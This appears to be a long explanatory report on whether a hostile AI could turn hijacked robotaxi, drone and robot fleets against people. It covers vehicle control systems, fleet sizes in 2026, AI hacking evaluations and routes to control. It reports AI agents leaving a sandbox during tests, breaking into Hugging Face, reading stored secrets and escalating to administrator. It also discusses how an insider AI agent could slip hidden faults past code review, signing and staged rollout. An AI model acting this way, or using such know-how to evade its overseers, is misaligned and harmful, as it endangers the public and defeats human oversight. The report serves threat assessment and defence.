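# Hijacked Civilian Vehicles, Drones and Robots as Weapons of a Hostile AI

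## What turning a civilian fleet into a weapon involves

Hijacking a civilian fleet means taking control of many networked machines at once through the software and servers they share. A fleet is a large number of machines made or operated by one company, such as the cars of one brand, the taxis of one self-driving company, the delivery drones of one retailer, or the robots in one chain of warehouses. Since about 2014, American security officials, car makers and researchers have asked whether somebody could turn such machines against the people around them. They mostly had terrorists or foreign governments in mind. The same question arises for a hostile AI, meaning an AI system that acts against people without a human attacker's orders.

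The answer depends partly on computer security and partly on more ordinary things, such as brakes, batteries and where people happen to be standing.

### The parts of a networked machine

This section uses a car as its main example because drones and robots have much the same parts. A car's sensors (cameras, radar, a satellite-navigation receiver, gauges on the wheels) feed a set of control units, the small computers that run the brakes, the steering, the motor and other functions. Many newer cars also have drive-by-wire, which lets electronic signals command the steering, braking or acceleration, and software can control only the parts it is electronically connected to. Consumer Watchdog's *How Self-Driving Cars Could Become Weapons Of Terror*, a repost of a newspaper article, reports that Isaac Porche of the RAND Corporation, a think tank, told a reporter in 2016 that the most secure car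 was probably a 1972 Volkswagen.

Software can be connected to a vehicle's brakes without having full control of them. Control authority is how far software can steer, accelerate or brake before hardware, another computer or a person overrides it. NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), voluntary guidance from the US road-safety agency, gives the example of a diagnostic function that workshops sometimes need to switch off the brake on a single wheel. NHTSA suggests that the manufacturer could let this function work only at low speed, prevent it from disabling all the brakes at once, and limit how long it lasts. Some machines also have a safety controller, a separate computer or circuit that limits or stops the machine whatever the main software commands. For example, a circuit can cut a warehouse robot's motors when someone steps too close.

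A car connects to the outside world through its telematics system, a built-in modem and the service behind it, which lets the car report data and accept remote commands such as unlocking. The maker's or operator's servers, called the backend, hold the customers' accounts, receive the data and send the commands. A car may also have a gateway, a filter between the modem and the brakes that passes only the kinds of message on an approved list. NHTSA recommends using a gateway and keeping wirelessly connected units separate from those that run braking, steering and propulsion.

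The backend can affect a car through remote commands and over-the-air updates. A remote command uses a function that engineers have already built, so an intruder who can send commands can do only what the maker's staff or the owner's phone app could already do. An over-the-air update, which delivers new software by radio or internet instead of in a workshop, can change the functions themselves, so makers protect updates more heavily. With code signing, the machine checks a cryptographic proof that the software comes from the holder of a secret signing key. NHTSA notes that the proof holds only while nobody else has the key. Many makers also use a staged rollout, sending the update to a small share of the fleet first and widening it only if nothing goes wrong.

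A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver on board, so its main software already controls speed and direction on public streets, which an ordinary connected car's software mostly cannot do. The operator's remote assistance staff can clarify a situation for the vehicle or suggest a path from a distance. When the vehicle cannot continue, it enters a minimal risk condition, a safe state, usually a stop.

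### The chain of conditions

For a hijacked fleet to kill on a large scale, all of the following have to hold.

1. The attacker reaches many machines, which in practice means getting into something they share, such as the backend or the update system.
2. The attacker can command their motion, at a speed and in a direction that could hurt someone.
3. The safety controllers, and anyone on board with a brake pedal or a stop button, fail to intervene, or the attacker manages to do harm within the limits they allow.
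4. There are people within the machines' reach.
5. The attack goes on for long enough before somebody or something stops it, whether that is the operator cutting the link, a wall, or a flat battery.

Because every condition has to hold for the same machine, the numbers multiply. Take an imaginary maker with 10,000 cars on the road, and an intruder who has got into the backend and reaches all of them. Half are models that accept a command to move: 5,000. In one car in ten the safety controller fails to step in: 500. One in five of those has a pedestrian in its path: 100. If each of these kills half a person on average before it stops, the total is 50 deaths. Now leave everything as it was, but let the safety controller fail in only one car in a thousand. That leaves 5 cars, one pedestrian in danger, and an expected toll of half a death. If none of the cars accepts a command to move, the toll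 from driving them into people is zero, although the intruder still "controls" 10,000 cars. (All these figures are invented; they only show the arithmetic.)

This calculation is too favourable to the defender in one respect, because it assumes that the safety controller fails at random in one car in ten. Cars in one fleet run the same software, so a flaw that defeats the controller in one may well defeat it in all, and the realistic probability for that step is closer to zero or one than to a tenth. Engineers call it correlated failure when many machines fail in the same way at once because they share software, servers or surroundings. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways this could happen with robots. One AI system on a central server might direct them all, or each might run an identical copy and receive the same misleading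 input. NHTSA's guidance treats the same danger as an access problem, warning that without controls, unauthorized wireless access "could scale rapidly to multiple vehicles". One of its remedies is to ensure that a password or key extracted from one vehicle never gives access to another.

The fourth condition is easy to misjudge because many of these machines carry people. An occupied car always has someone within reach. The 2016 article that Consumer Watchdog reposted opens with a scenario in which a hostile nation's hackers order large numbers of cars to accelerate and turn hard, flipping them and killing their passengers. But a passenger in danger may also be able to brake. An empty robotaxi has no one on board to do so, but it can only harm people outside it.

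Time is the factor defenders can influence most. NHTSA advises manufacturers to prepare to change the routing of network traffic quickly, for one vehicle or for all of them. It notes that in 2015 a mobile carrier provided the first fix for a car vulnerability by blocking the traffic that could reach it. Researchers had already found that flaw, but an operator who learns of one from crashes can only start responding after the attack has begun.

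### Data, stopping and driving

News reports speak of "hacked" cars for three quite different results.

In the mildest kind of attack, the intruder takes data or opens doors but does not move the vehicle. The owner can lose their privacy or their car, and location data might help someone who wants to kill a particular person.

A more serious result is that the machines stop. A car that halts in fast traffic can cause a fatal crash, and a few thousand stationary cars could block ambulances. The deaths would depend on traffic and luck, though, and the attacker could not choose who died. Unlike in every other hostile use of a machine, the safety systems help the attacker. Robotaxis are designed to stop when something goes wrong, so few controllers would reject a command to stop. For that reason alone, stopping a fleet is probably much easier than driving it.

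Driving machines into people requires all five conditions. It is the only one of the three results that turns a fleet into a weapon an attacker can aim.

A Tesla case from March 2017 shows how easily the three can be confused. According to Electrek's *The Big Tesla Hack*, an independent security researcher, Jason Hughes, found flaws in the company's servers that let him get information about any car in the fleet and send commands to it. The headline says that he "gained control over the entire fleet", which is fair as a description of his reach, but he had much less control over the cars' motion. Tesla's cars then had a feature called Summon, which let an owner move an empty car forward or backward a few dozen feet. Hughes used it from North Carolina to move one car in California while he was on the phone with Tesla's head of software security, but he could not have made the fleet drive around.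 Much of this account rests on Hughes's own word and his bug report, though Electrek's writer had tested part of it by having Hughes locate the writer's car from its identification number. Tesla paid Hughes $50,000 and fixed the main flaw within hours, helped by the fact that he had emailed the company his findings.

### The warnings of 2014 to 2018

The earliest well-known warning was about individual driverless cars, not fleets. It came from a restricted FBI report that the Guardian obtained in 2014 through a public records request, and the Guardian's account appears in The Irish Times as *FBI warns driverless cars could be ‘lethal weapons’*. Agents in the bureau's Strategic Issues Group wrote that autonomy would make a car "more of a potential lethal weapon" than it already was. For example, "bad actors" could do things that need both hands or take their eyes off the road. The article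 imagined suspects shooting from a self-driving getaway car, and it also guessed that the FBI feared self-driving cars full of explosives. The report was a forecast and was not based on any incident. Google's newest prototype then had a top speed of 25 miles an hour, and the agents doubted that autonomous cars would be much use in a chase.

Two years later, John Carlin, the US Assistant Attorney General who ran the Justice Department's national security division, had more evidence to cite. In an April 2016 speech to automotive engineers, *Assistant Attorney General John P. Carlin Delivers Opening Remarks at the SAE*, Carlin (2016) described a 2015 demonstration in which researchers remotely stopped a sports utility vehicle on a highway near St. Louis. They could also disable its brakes and affect its steering. The maker recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. Carlin also cited a public warning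 about remote exploits of vehicles that the FBI and the road-safety agency had issued in March 2016.

On 14 July 2016 a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people. Eight days later Assistant Attorney General John Carlin told a car-industry conference that with autonomous cars "the consequences are so much greater" (Szczesny, *Connected, self-drive cars pose serious new security challenges*, 2016). He reasoned that terrorists who urge people to drive trucks into crowds would think of sending an autonomous car. He said they did not have the capability yet, and according to The CyberWire's summary of the session, *CNN Q&A on automotive cybersecurity with Assistant Attorney General John Carlin* (2016), he added that they would. By September the Justice Department had a team of five to ten people studying connected devices, and Carlin told Reuters that it did "not want to be alarmist"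 (Fortune, *Why the Justice Department Is Taking a Closer Look at Connected Devices*, 2016).

Carlin's evidence does not fully support his comparison. The 2015 demonstration showed that an attacker could manipulate one vehicle's controls, and the recall showed how many vehicles needed the repair. Neither showed that anyone could remotely steer a car into a crowd, let alone several cars. One hijacked car is a smaller weapon than a truck with a determined driver, so Carlin's phrase "so much greater" would be accurate only if an attacker controlled many cars at once. He did not say how an attacker would gain that control.

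In the article that Consumer Watchdog reposted, Mary Cummings, who directed a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, said that thousands of cars coordinating among themselves would be harder to attack than one central traffic system, which would be "a single point of failure". Porche thought an attack by a state was possible but expected states to hesitate because others could read it as an act of war. That restraint depends on the attacker fearing retaliation, and it is unclear why a hostile AI would.

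In July 2017, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told US state governors that "somebody achieving a fleet-wide hack" was one of the biggest concerns for autonomous vehicles (Security Today, *Preventing a “Fleet-wide” Hack is Tesla’s Top Security Priority*, 2017). As an example, he said that someone could send every autonomous Tesla to Rhode Island as a prank, and that this would be the end of Tesla. He offered the governors no evidence for the danger, though Hughes had reported the flaws he had found only four months earlier. Brown's *Elon Musk Just Revealed Why a Mass Tesla Hack is 'Impossible'* sets out the defences Musk described. Passengers would have an override button that no software could overrule and that would also cut the link to the servers, and the powertrain and brakes would have their own encryption. Such a button would be a very good safety controller, provided that someone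 is in the car to press it. Musk was describing his own company's product, however, and he reported no test of it.

Two months later Yarkoni (2017), whose company sells protection for fleets, asked in *Fleet Security* whether a film scene of mass car hijacking could happen in real life and answered yes. He cited two thieves in Houston who had stolen more than 30 Jeeps, a black market in car-app passwords, phone apps through which researchers could unlock cars and sometimes start them, and ransomware that had shut five Renault-Nissan plants. None of these examples involved driving a car remotely.

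The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI brought these concerns together. Its 26 authors drew on a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 and on later research, and they considered technology that existed or was plausible within five years. The new attacks they expected included ones that cause autonomous vehicles to crash, and they thought a service robot could be "hacked from afar to carry out an attack indoors". But their worst case for a compromised central server concerned military weapons, and the killing in their best-known physical scenario requires no hacking, because the assassin buys a cleaning robot for cash and hides a bomb in it. Brundage and colleagues say the scenarios are "not intended to be definitive forecasts". They also considered only attacks by an individual or an organisation, so their analysis, like every other warning from these years, does not cover a hostile AI acting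 for itself.

The United States has since made a rule to address this worry, with a foreign state as the attacker. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) bars imports and sales of connected cars with certain Chinese or Russian communication or self-driving technology. It names two dangers, the taking of data and the "remote access and manipulation" of vehicles, which covers both stopping a car and driving it. Its reasoning is that China and Russia can legally compel companies to cooperate, and a manufacturer already has access to its vehicles without hacking them. The rule applies only to vehicles under 10,001 pounds. The Bureau left trucks and buses to a separate rule because their supply chain is more complex.

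## How many vehicles, drones and robots can be commanded remotely

Millions of cars exchange data with their makers' servers, but far fewer can be sent across a city by a remote server. Four large robotaxi operators had a combined total of a little over 10,000 vehicles on the road or on a state register in autumn 2026. An attacker who wanted to aim cars at people would have roughly that many available, unless they could rewrite the software of the millions of other connected cars.

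### Connected cars and movable machines

Connected cars far outnumber the other vehicles that could be commanded remotely. After the 2015 highway demonstration, one maker recalled about 1.4 million vehicles, roughly a hundred times the number of robotaxis in service today.

These cars are also the least useful class to an attacker. In normal use, the backend can locate such a car, unlock it and, on some models, start the engine. None of these commands steers the car or makes it move. An intruder in the backend could send only the same commands, unless they could also change the car's software.

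It is less clear whether to count cars with driver assistance. Their software can steer and brake, but it normally does so with a driver in the seat, and hardly any remote commands use that ability. Tesla's Summon feature was an exception, though only over a very short distance. These cars far outnumber robotaxis, so the robotaxi count is a minimum. The number of vehicles that can be moved remotely might rise very quickly if an attacker compromised the update system and sent these cars new software.

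The classes differ in what they accept and in who normally sends it.

| Class | Remote commands in normal use | Usual sender |
|---|---|---|
| Connected cars | Requests for data, door locks, sometimes engine start | Maker's backend, owner's phone |
| Cars with driver assistance | The same; on a few models, a slow move over a short distance | Maker's backend, owner's phone |
| Robotaxis | Destination, suggested path, stop | Operator's backend and remote assistance staff |
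| Consumer drones | Full control of flight | Pilot's handset, within radio range |
| Delivery drones | Route, return, landing | Operator's servers |
| Crop-spraying drones | Flight path over a field, stop | Operator near the field |
| Warehouse robots | Destination inside the building, stop | Server that directs the robots on the site |
| Humanoid robots | From single movements to whole tasks, depending on the model | Owner's handset or server, sometimes the maker |

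Consumer drones and warehouse robots far outnumber robotaxis, but a pilot's handset controls only one drone, and a warehouse server controls only the robots in one building. Breaking into either would not give an attacker control of the thousands of identical machines elsewhere. In a delivery fleet, by contrast, every drone gets its routes from the same operator.

### Robotaxis

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs the largest American fleet. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), which relays a 19 October report by the news site Semafor. People familiar with the company's plans told Semafor that it was aiming for 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo does not disclose the exact size of its fleet, and *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet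 Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts it at 4,000 to 4,500.

The target for 2026 looks doubtful, because going from 4,000 to 8,000 cars between late October and New Year would take nearly 400 additional cars a week. The fleet does not seem to have grown nearly that fast over the summer, since a recall in June already covered almost 4,000 Waymo vehicles (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The recall may have included cars that were not yet carrying passengers, in which case the fleet in service has grown more since then than it appears. However, Herger reports that Waymo planned to have imported 5,100 vehicles from Zeekr, a Chinese car brand, by the end of the year. That would supply enough cars, though Waymo still has to fit each one with its sensors.

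There is more time to meet the 2027 target, and Waymo has met a similar one before. CBT News' *Waymo will double its robotaxi fleet by 2026* reported a plan to grow from 1,500 vehicles to 3,500, and the June recall shows that the fleet had passed 3,500. Stumpf adds that Hyundai expects to build "tens of thousands" of robotaxis for Waymo. If the fleet reached 20,000, Waymo alone would have about twice as many robotaxis as Waymo, Tesla and two large Chinese operators now have combined.

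Tesla's fleet is smaller and growing faster, at least on paper. Texas keeps a public register of the vehicles that each company may run there without a driver. On 11 November 2026, Tesla Mag (2026), a French site that follows the company, counted 1,302 Tesla vehicles and 1,297 Waymo vehicles on the register. Tesla had declared 739 a month earlier. The Tesla vehicles included 573 Cybercabs, a model with no steering wheel or pedals for a passenger to use.

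Tesla Mag warns that a declared vehicle is not necessarily in service, and the register does not record whether a safety employee rides along. Waymo's entry suggests how wide the gap between declared and working vehicles could be. On 1 September, *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduced a Bloomberg breakdown that gave Waymo more than 300 cars in Austin, 100 in Dallas, more than 50 in Houston and some dozens in San Antonio. That makes about 500 in Texas, against 1,297 on the register ten weeks later. Some of the difference will be growth. But if the register overstates Tesla's working fleet by a similar factor, Tesla had perhaps 500 robotaxis on Texas streets rather than 1,300.

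The Chinese operators together are about as large as the American ones. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026 and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its stock-exchange filing *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). The company was also negotiating to place more than 4,000 vehicles abroad. Its self-driving heavy trucks have also gone into mass production. The filing's summary gives no number for the trucks, but even a few hundred would matter, because a truck does far more damage than a car when it hits a crowd.

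WeRide, a rival of Pony.ai, reported about 4,100 self-driving vehicles at the end of October. 凤凰网's *文远知行2026年第三季度收入增长88%，为何经调整亏损扩大了22%？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's results, says more than 2,300 of these were robotaxis and about 600 vehicles of all kinds were in the Middle East. WeRide's total is not comparable with Waymo's because only a little more than half of WeRide's vehicles are robotaxis.

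The fleet of Baidu's service, Apollo Go, is the hardest to estimate. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a news report on Baidu's third-quarter results, gives 30 cities and about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) of autonomous driving in the quarter, but no number of cars. In California, Waymo covered 33.3 million miles in the same quarter with at least 2,100 cars, or at most about 16,000 miles per car. At that rate, Apollo Go would have needed roughly 1,300 cars, and more if each drove less.

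| Operator | Vehicles | Date (2026) | Stated or reported plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 4,000 | October | 8,000 by end of 2026; 20,000 by end of 2027 |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 | 30 September | 3,500 by end of 2026 |
| WeRide | More than 2,300 robotaxis | End of October | |
| Tesla | 1,302 declared in Texas | 11 November | |
| Apollo Go | Perhaps 1,300 or more (estimate) | Third quarter | |

The first four rows add up to about 10,400, and the estimate for Apollo Go brings the total to nearly 12,000. The true figure could easily be a couple of thousand higher or lower, because the companies' counts are from different dates and Tesla's number is what the company declared.

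Waymo's cars receive instructions from outside throughout the day. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed the company's filings with the state's utilities regulator for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo's remote assistance staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times in those three months, or roughly 1,750 times a day and about once every 200 miles. The company can also change what its cars do as a group. For example, it stopped driving on freeways for more than two months and let its cars back gradually from the end of July.

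According to Hubbard's figures, Waymo's cars had no passenger on board for 47.9% of the miles they drove in California, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. So at any given moment, roughly half of the moving cars have no passenger who would be at risk in a hijacking.

### Humanoid robots

Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) attributes these figures to the research firm Counterpoint. The total is more than three times the number of robotaxis, but the two counts are not directly comparable, because a shipped robot may be sitting unused while most robotaxis are in daily service.

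Analysts agree that shipments of humanoid robots are growing, but their estimates for the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 to 36,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100 from one firm, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. 世界新聞網's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%* (2026) adds nearly 25,000 from the market researcher IDC and 36,000 from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan. The true number was probably close to the three lowest estimates, because they are fairly close together and an industry alliance has a reason to count generously.

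Around 5,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2025, judging by the year-on-year growth reported by IDC (432%) and Counterpoint (close to 300%). IDC expects annual shipments to pass 750,000 in 2030. That forecast deserves little weight because the market is young and 2030 is years away, but humanoids would still far outnumber robotaxis if shipments grew much less than IDC expects.

Where the robots go matters as much as how many there are. Most of the third quarter's growth in humanoid shipments came from robots that serve the public, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Counterpoint expects one maker, AgiBot, to have about 1,000 robots in the Chinese company Chimelong's theme parks by the end of 2026. Few other places will have so many robots of one make so close to crowds. Unitree, another large maker, mostly ships its robots in small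 batches to researchers, teachers and entertainers. Humanoids in factories and warehouses were still largely on trial, and Counterpoint expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

### What one breach would reach

Each of these totals combines several companies' fleets, but an intruder who breaches one company would reach only that company's fleet. The flaws that Hughes found in 2017 gave him access only to Tesla's cars. Someone who got into Waymo's backend would reach about 4,000 robotaxis, between a third and two fifths of the known total, and a breach at Pony.ai would expose about 2,800. To reach all the known robotaxis, an attacker would have to break into at least five companies in two countries before the later ones cut their links.

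A single fleet is spread out. In the September breakdown, Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, and a few hundred or a few dozen in each of the other cities. Los Angeles was the densest of the large ones. Bloomberg put its service area at more than 120 square miles, which works out to about seven cars per square mile, or fewer if the area was much larger than 120. Phoenix had between one and two cars per square mile.

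Humanoid production is similarly concentrated. According to IT之家, AgiBot had 28.8% of the third quarter's shipments, Unitree 26.1% and UBTECH 19.8%, or about three quarters between them. Two companies had about that share in the first half of the year, so the market has become slightly less concentrated at the top. Combining IDC's share for the first half with Counterpoint's for the third quarter puts AgiBot's shipments over the nine months at roughly 12,000 or 13,000, about three times the number of cars Waymo has. Whether a breach at AgiBot would reach all of these robots depends on how many stay connected to the company after the sale.

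Nearly all of these makers are in China. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) covers the first half of 2026. A later report, TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), gives a lower figure, apparently because IDC was counting robots shipped to customers in China. The American rule on Chinese technology in connected cars does not cover humanoids. A shared home country is less useful to any attacker than a shared server, because AgiBot and Unitree are competitors with separate systems. It would matter mainly if a government ordered the companies to cooperate.

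Counting vehicles by maker can also understate how many share the same software. WeRide sells driver-assistance software to car makers, and a flaw in a supplier's software could appear in cars from several unrelated brands. WeRide says this business is growing fast but has not said how much it earns from it.

Counting vehicles by owner can also understate how many a single breach could reach. Pony.ai's equipment sales grew mainly because it delivered complete robotaxis to partners, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026), and WeRide competes for partners with a similar arrangement. Several companies may then own cars that run one company's driving software. It is more accurate to count vehicles by the company that writes their software and sends the updates.

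Several operators can also share a ride-hailing app. Uber works with Waymo in Austin and Atlanta and with WeRide abroad, and it is testing cars with Apollo Go in London. But an app that passes on a customer's trip has much less authority over a car than the operator does. It can presumably request a pick-up at an address, while the car's own software still controls how it drives there and whether it stops for people in front of it.

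## How a hostile AI could gain control of a fleet

A hostile AI could reach a fleet's shared servers and software in three ways. It could break into the company's computers from outside. It could already work at the company as an agent (an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself), writing code or running servers. Or it could be the model that drives the cars or moves the robots, and so have control from the start.

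In 2026, AI agents broke into a real company's network without a person directing them. There is much less evidence that they could then steer a car, and no public evidence that any have tried.

### Breaking in from outside

An AI outside the company starts with only the access that anyone on the internet has. It has to get into the company's network and then reach the servers that send commands or updates, all without the staff noticing. It would still have to get past the gateway in each car, code signing and the safety controllers.

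The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has tested how well they can do the middle part of this. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Capturing all of it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had captured the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of computers that run industrial equipment.

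A month later, a newer version of the same model captured The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be partly luck. The Cooling Tower result matters more here because that test includes industrial controllers, which are closer to a car's control units than office computers are. In April, the model had got stuck among Cooling Tower's ordinary computers, before the industrial part.

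AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks, each rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt, so the tests can no longer measure its limit.

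The simulated networks were easy targets. They were small and undefended, and the model started with some access to them and was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Sceptics went further and accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. That is a fair point against treating one model as unique, but car makers should be more worried if several models can do this.

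OpenAI's tests of its GPT-6 Astra model used better-protected targets. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level in its safety rules that calls for stronger safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that it had. A model counts as Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

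- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, with no human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. It also scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recent browser flaws. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI was grading its own model, but it had some reason to avoid a rating that delayed its product. Its post does not describe any test on a vehicle.

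### The July break-in

The best evidence so far that AI can hack real targets came from an unplanned incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was running several models through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, on computers that were supposed to have no internet access. Without being told to, agents got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for help with the exercises. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of the company's working servers, took complete control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories.

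OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the exercises, and it believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. But they would not help against an AI that runs without them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable. Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

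Most of this account comes from OpenAI itself, which had the security company CrowdStrike help check it. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis, but according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July.

An OpenAI agent first got onto the internet without permission on 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the tests could continue. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, eight weeks after the first breach. If an AI prepared to seize a fleet this quietly, the operator could well notice nothing until the AI took control of the cars.

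The agents were trying to pass a test. Of its 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with each other came from that group. An AI with such a motive has no reason to drive cars into people, but robotaxis depend on servers, so it could stop a fleet by accidentally overloading one. Earlier in July, the agents had sent so much traffic through one of OpenAI's internal servers that it went down.

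OpenAI later simulated the situation to see which models would attack the systems around an exercise instead of solving the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is weak evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere, because OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about.

### From a company's servers to a moving vehicle

The relevance of these results to vehicles depends on what the intruder wants the vehicles to do. A maker's backend runs on ordinary servers, so the skills that AISI and OpenAI measured apply to it fairly directly. But an AI that took over a backend could send only the commands the maker has built in. Most connected cars have no remote command for driving, and a robotaxi's own software would still avoid pedestrians.

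Driving the vehicles into people would normally require changing the software on board, which takes specialised knowledge. Control units differ between makers and often between models, and a change that works on one may disable another. Engineers catch such failures by testing on real hardware, which an AI on a distant server does not have. The researchers who took over the brakes of a car in 2015 had a car to practise on. This obstacle is smaller for an intruder in the maker's network, where the engineers keep their source code and designs.

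Published research on AI and vehicle software is at a much earlier stage than the work on company networks. *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes an attempt to have two language models write programs that test suspected flaws in Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. The attempt failed at several stages. Some of the test programs seemed to work only because they replaced or bypassed the code they were meant to test. *LLMSec-AV* (2026), also on Autoware, distinguishes between places that a model flags as weak and weaknesses that cause a detectable fault when the software runs. Even a confirmed fault may only crash the driving program, which is more likely to stop the car than to let an attacker steer it at a target.

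Other work has included attacks, but only on imitation vehicles. *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (2026) lists a language model that generated attacks on a software simulation of a car's internal network.

Relying on this gap for long would be unwise, because Cooling Tower remained unsolved for only about a month between AISI's two reports. Security engineers in the car industry also expect AI to supply much of the missing expertise. Louis Nguyen, who leads a cybersecurity team at the engineering company FEV, gave the opinion at a 2026 industry conference that an attacker with a cursory knowledge of cars can now have an AI agent supply the rest, but he cited no case (Mobility Engineering Technology, *AI Excites and Scares Cybersecurity Professionals at WCX*).

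Cars are also becoming more like the computers that AI systems are already good at attacking. Carmakers are replacing dozens of small control units with a few powerful computers. Victor Murray of the Southwest Research Institute said at the same conference that such a vehicle "starts to look more like an IT server" and so would attract a new group of attackers. He estimated that there had been about 400 attacks on vehicles so far, a number he called incredibly small.

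### Working inside the company

An AI agent that works for the manufacturer, the operator or one of their suppliers already has access that an outsider would have to gain. Depending on its job, it can read the source code, propose changes or manage servers. Code signing does not stop it, because the company signs the code its agents write. The remaining checks are review by someone else, tests in simulation and on the road, and a staged rollout. These catch accidental faults well but are weaker against a fault that an agent has deliberately written to stay hidden.

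Car makers already use AI to write a great deal of code. Mary Barra, the chief executive of General Motors, told investors in spring 2026 that AI generates nearly 90% of the code written by the company's autonomy team. According to Jalopnik's *Almost 90% Of GM's Next-Gen Super Cruise Code Is AI-Generated* (2026), the team is working on a version of GM's driver assistance that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, due in 2028. Much of this code is probably not in customers' cars yet. The figure also doesn't show how much the AI decides, since it could cover an agent that builds a whole feature or an engineer who accepts suggestions line by line.

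Less information is available about robotaxi companies. Waymo does not appear to have published what share of its new code AI generates. The Decoder reports that AI generates 75% of new code at Waymo's sister company, Google, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers review it.

None of these companies is known to let an agent send code to vehicles without human approval, but National Law Review's *Auto AI Moves from Pilot to Production* describes two changes that could weaken the checks. AI now reviews vehicle code as well as writing it, and if the same model does both jobs, a hostile model would be inspecting its own work. GM also says that AI and simulation allow it to do less physical testing. Results from a test drive are harder to fake than results from a simulator that the agents may help maintain, although a test drive will not expose every hidden fault.

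The July incident is also evidence about insiders, because the agents were OpenAI's own and ran on its computers. Besides attacking Hugging Face, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. Axios reports that in a separate test run, another model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make itself an administrator. That key was for verifying logins, unlike the keys that protect a car maker's updates. Few car makers would have an agent do hacking exercises inside their own network, so their agents should have less reason to look for weaknesses. But OpenAI probably knows more about containing AI agents than a car maker does.

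An AI with inside access could also reach cars with driver assistance. Tesla's Full Self-Driving has 1.28 million active subscribers, according to InsideEVs, and they all depend on software from one company. Nearly all of these cars have a driver who can take over, which could limit what a hostile update achieves.

### The model as the driver

A model that drives the vehicle already controls the motion of every car that runs it, and only a safeguard between its decisions and the brakes can stop it. Today's robotaxis are unlikely to contain a hostile AI of this kind. Their software is trained to drive, and nothing suggests that it has any aim beyond the trip or understands people except as things to avoid. The danger would come from giving the job to a general-purpose model that can plan and have other aims.

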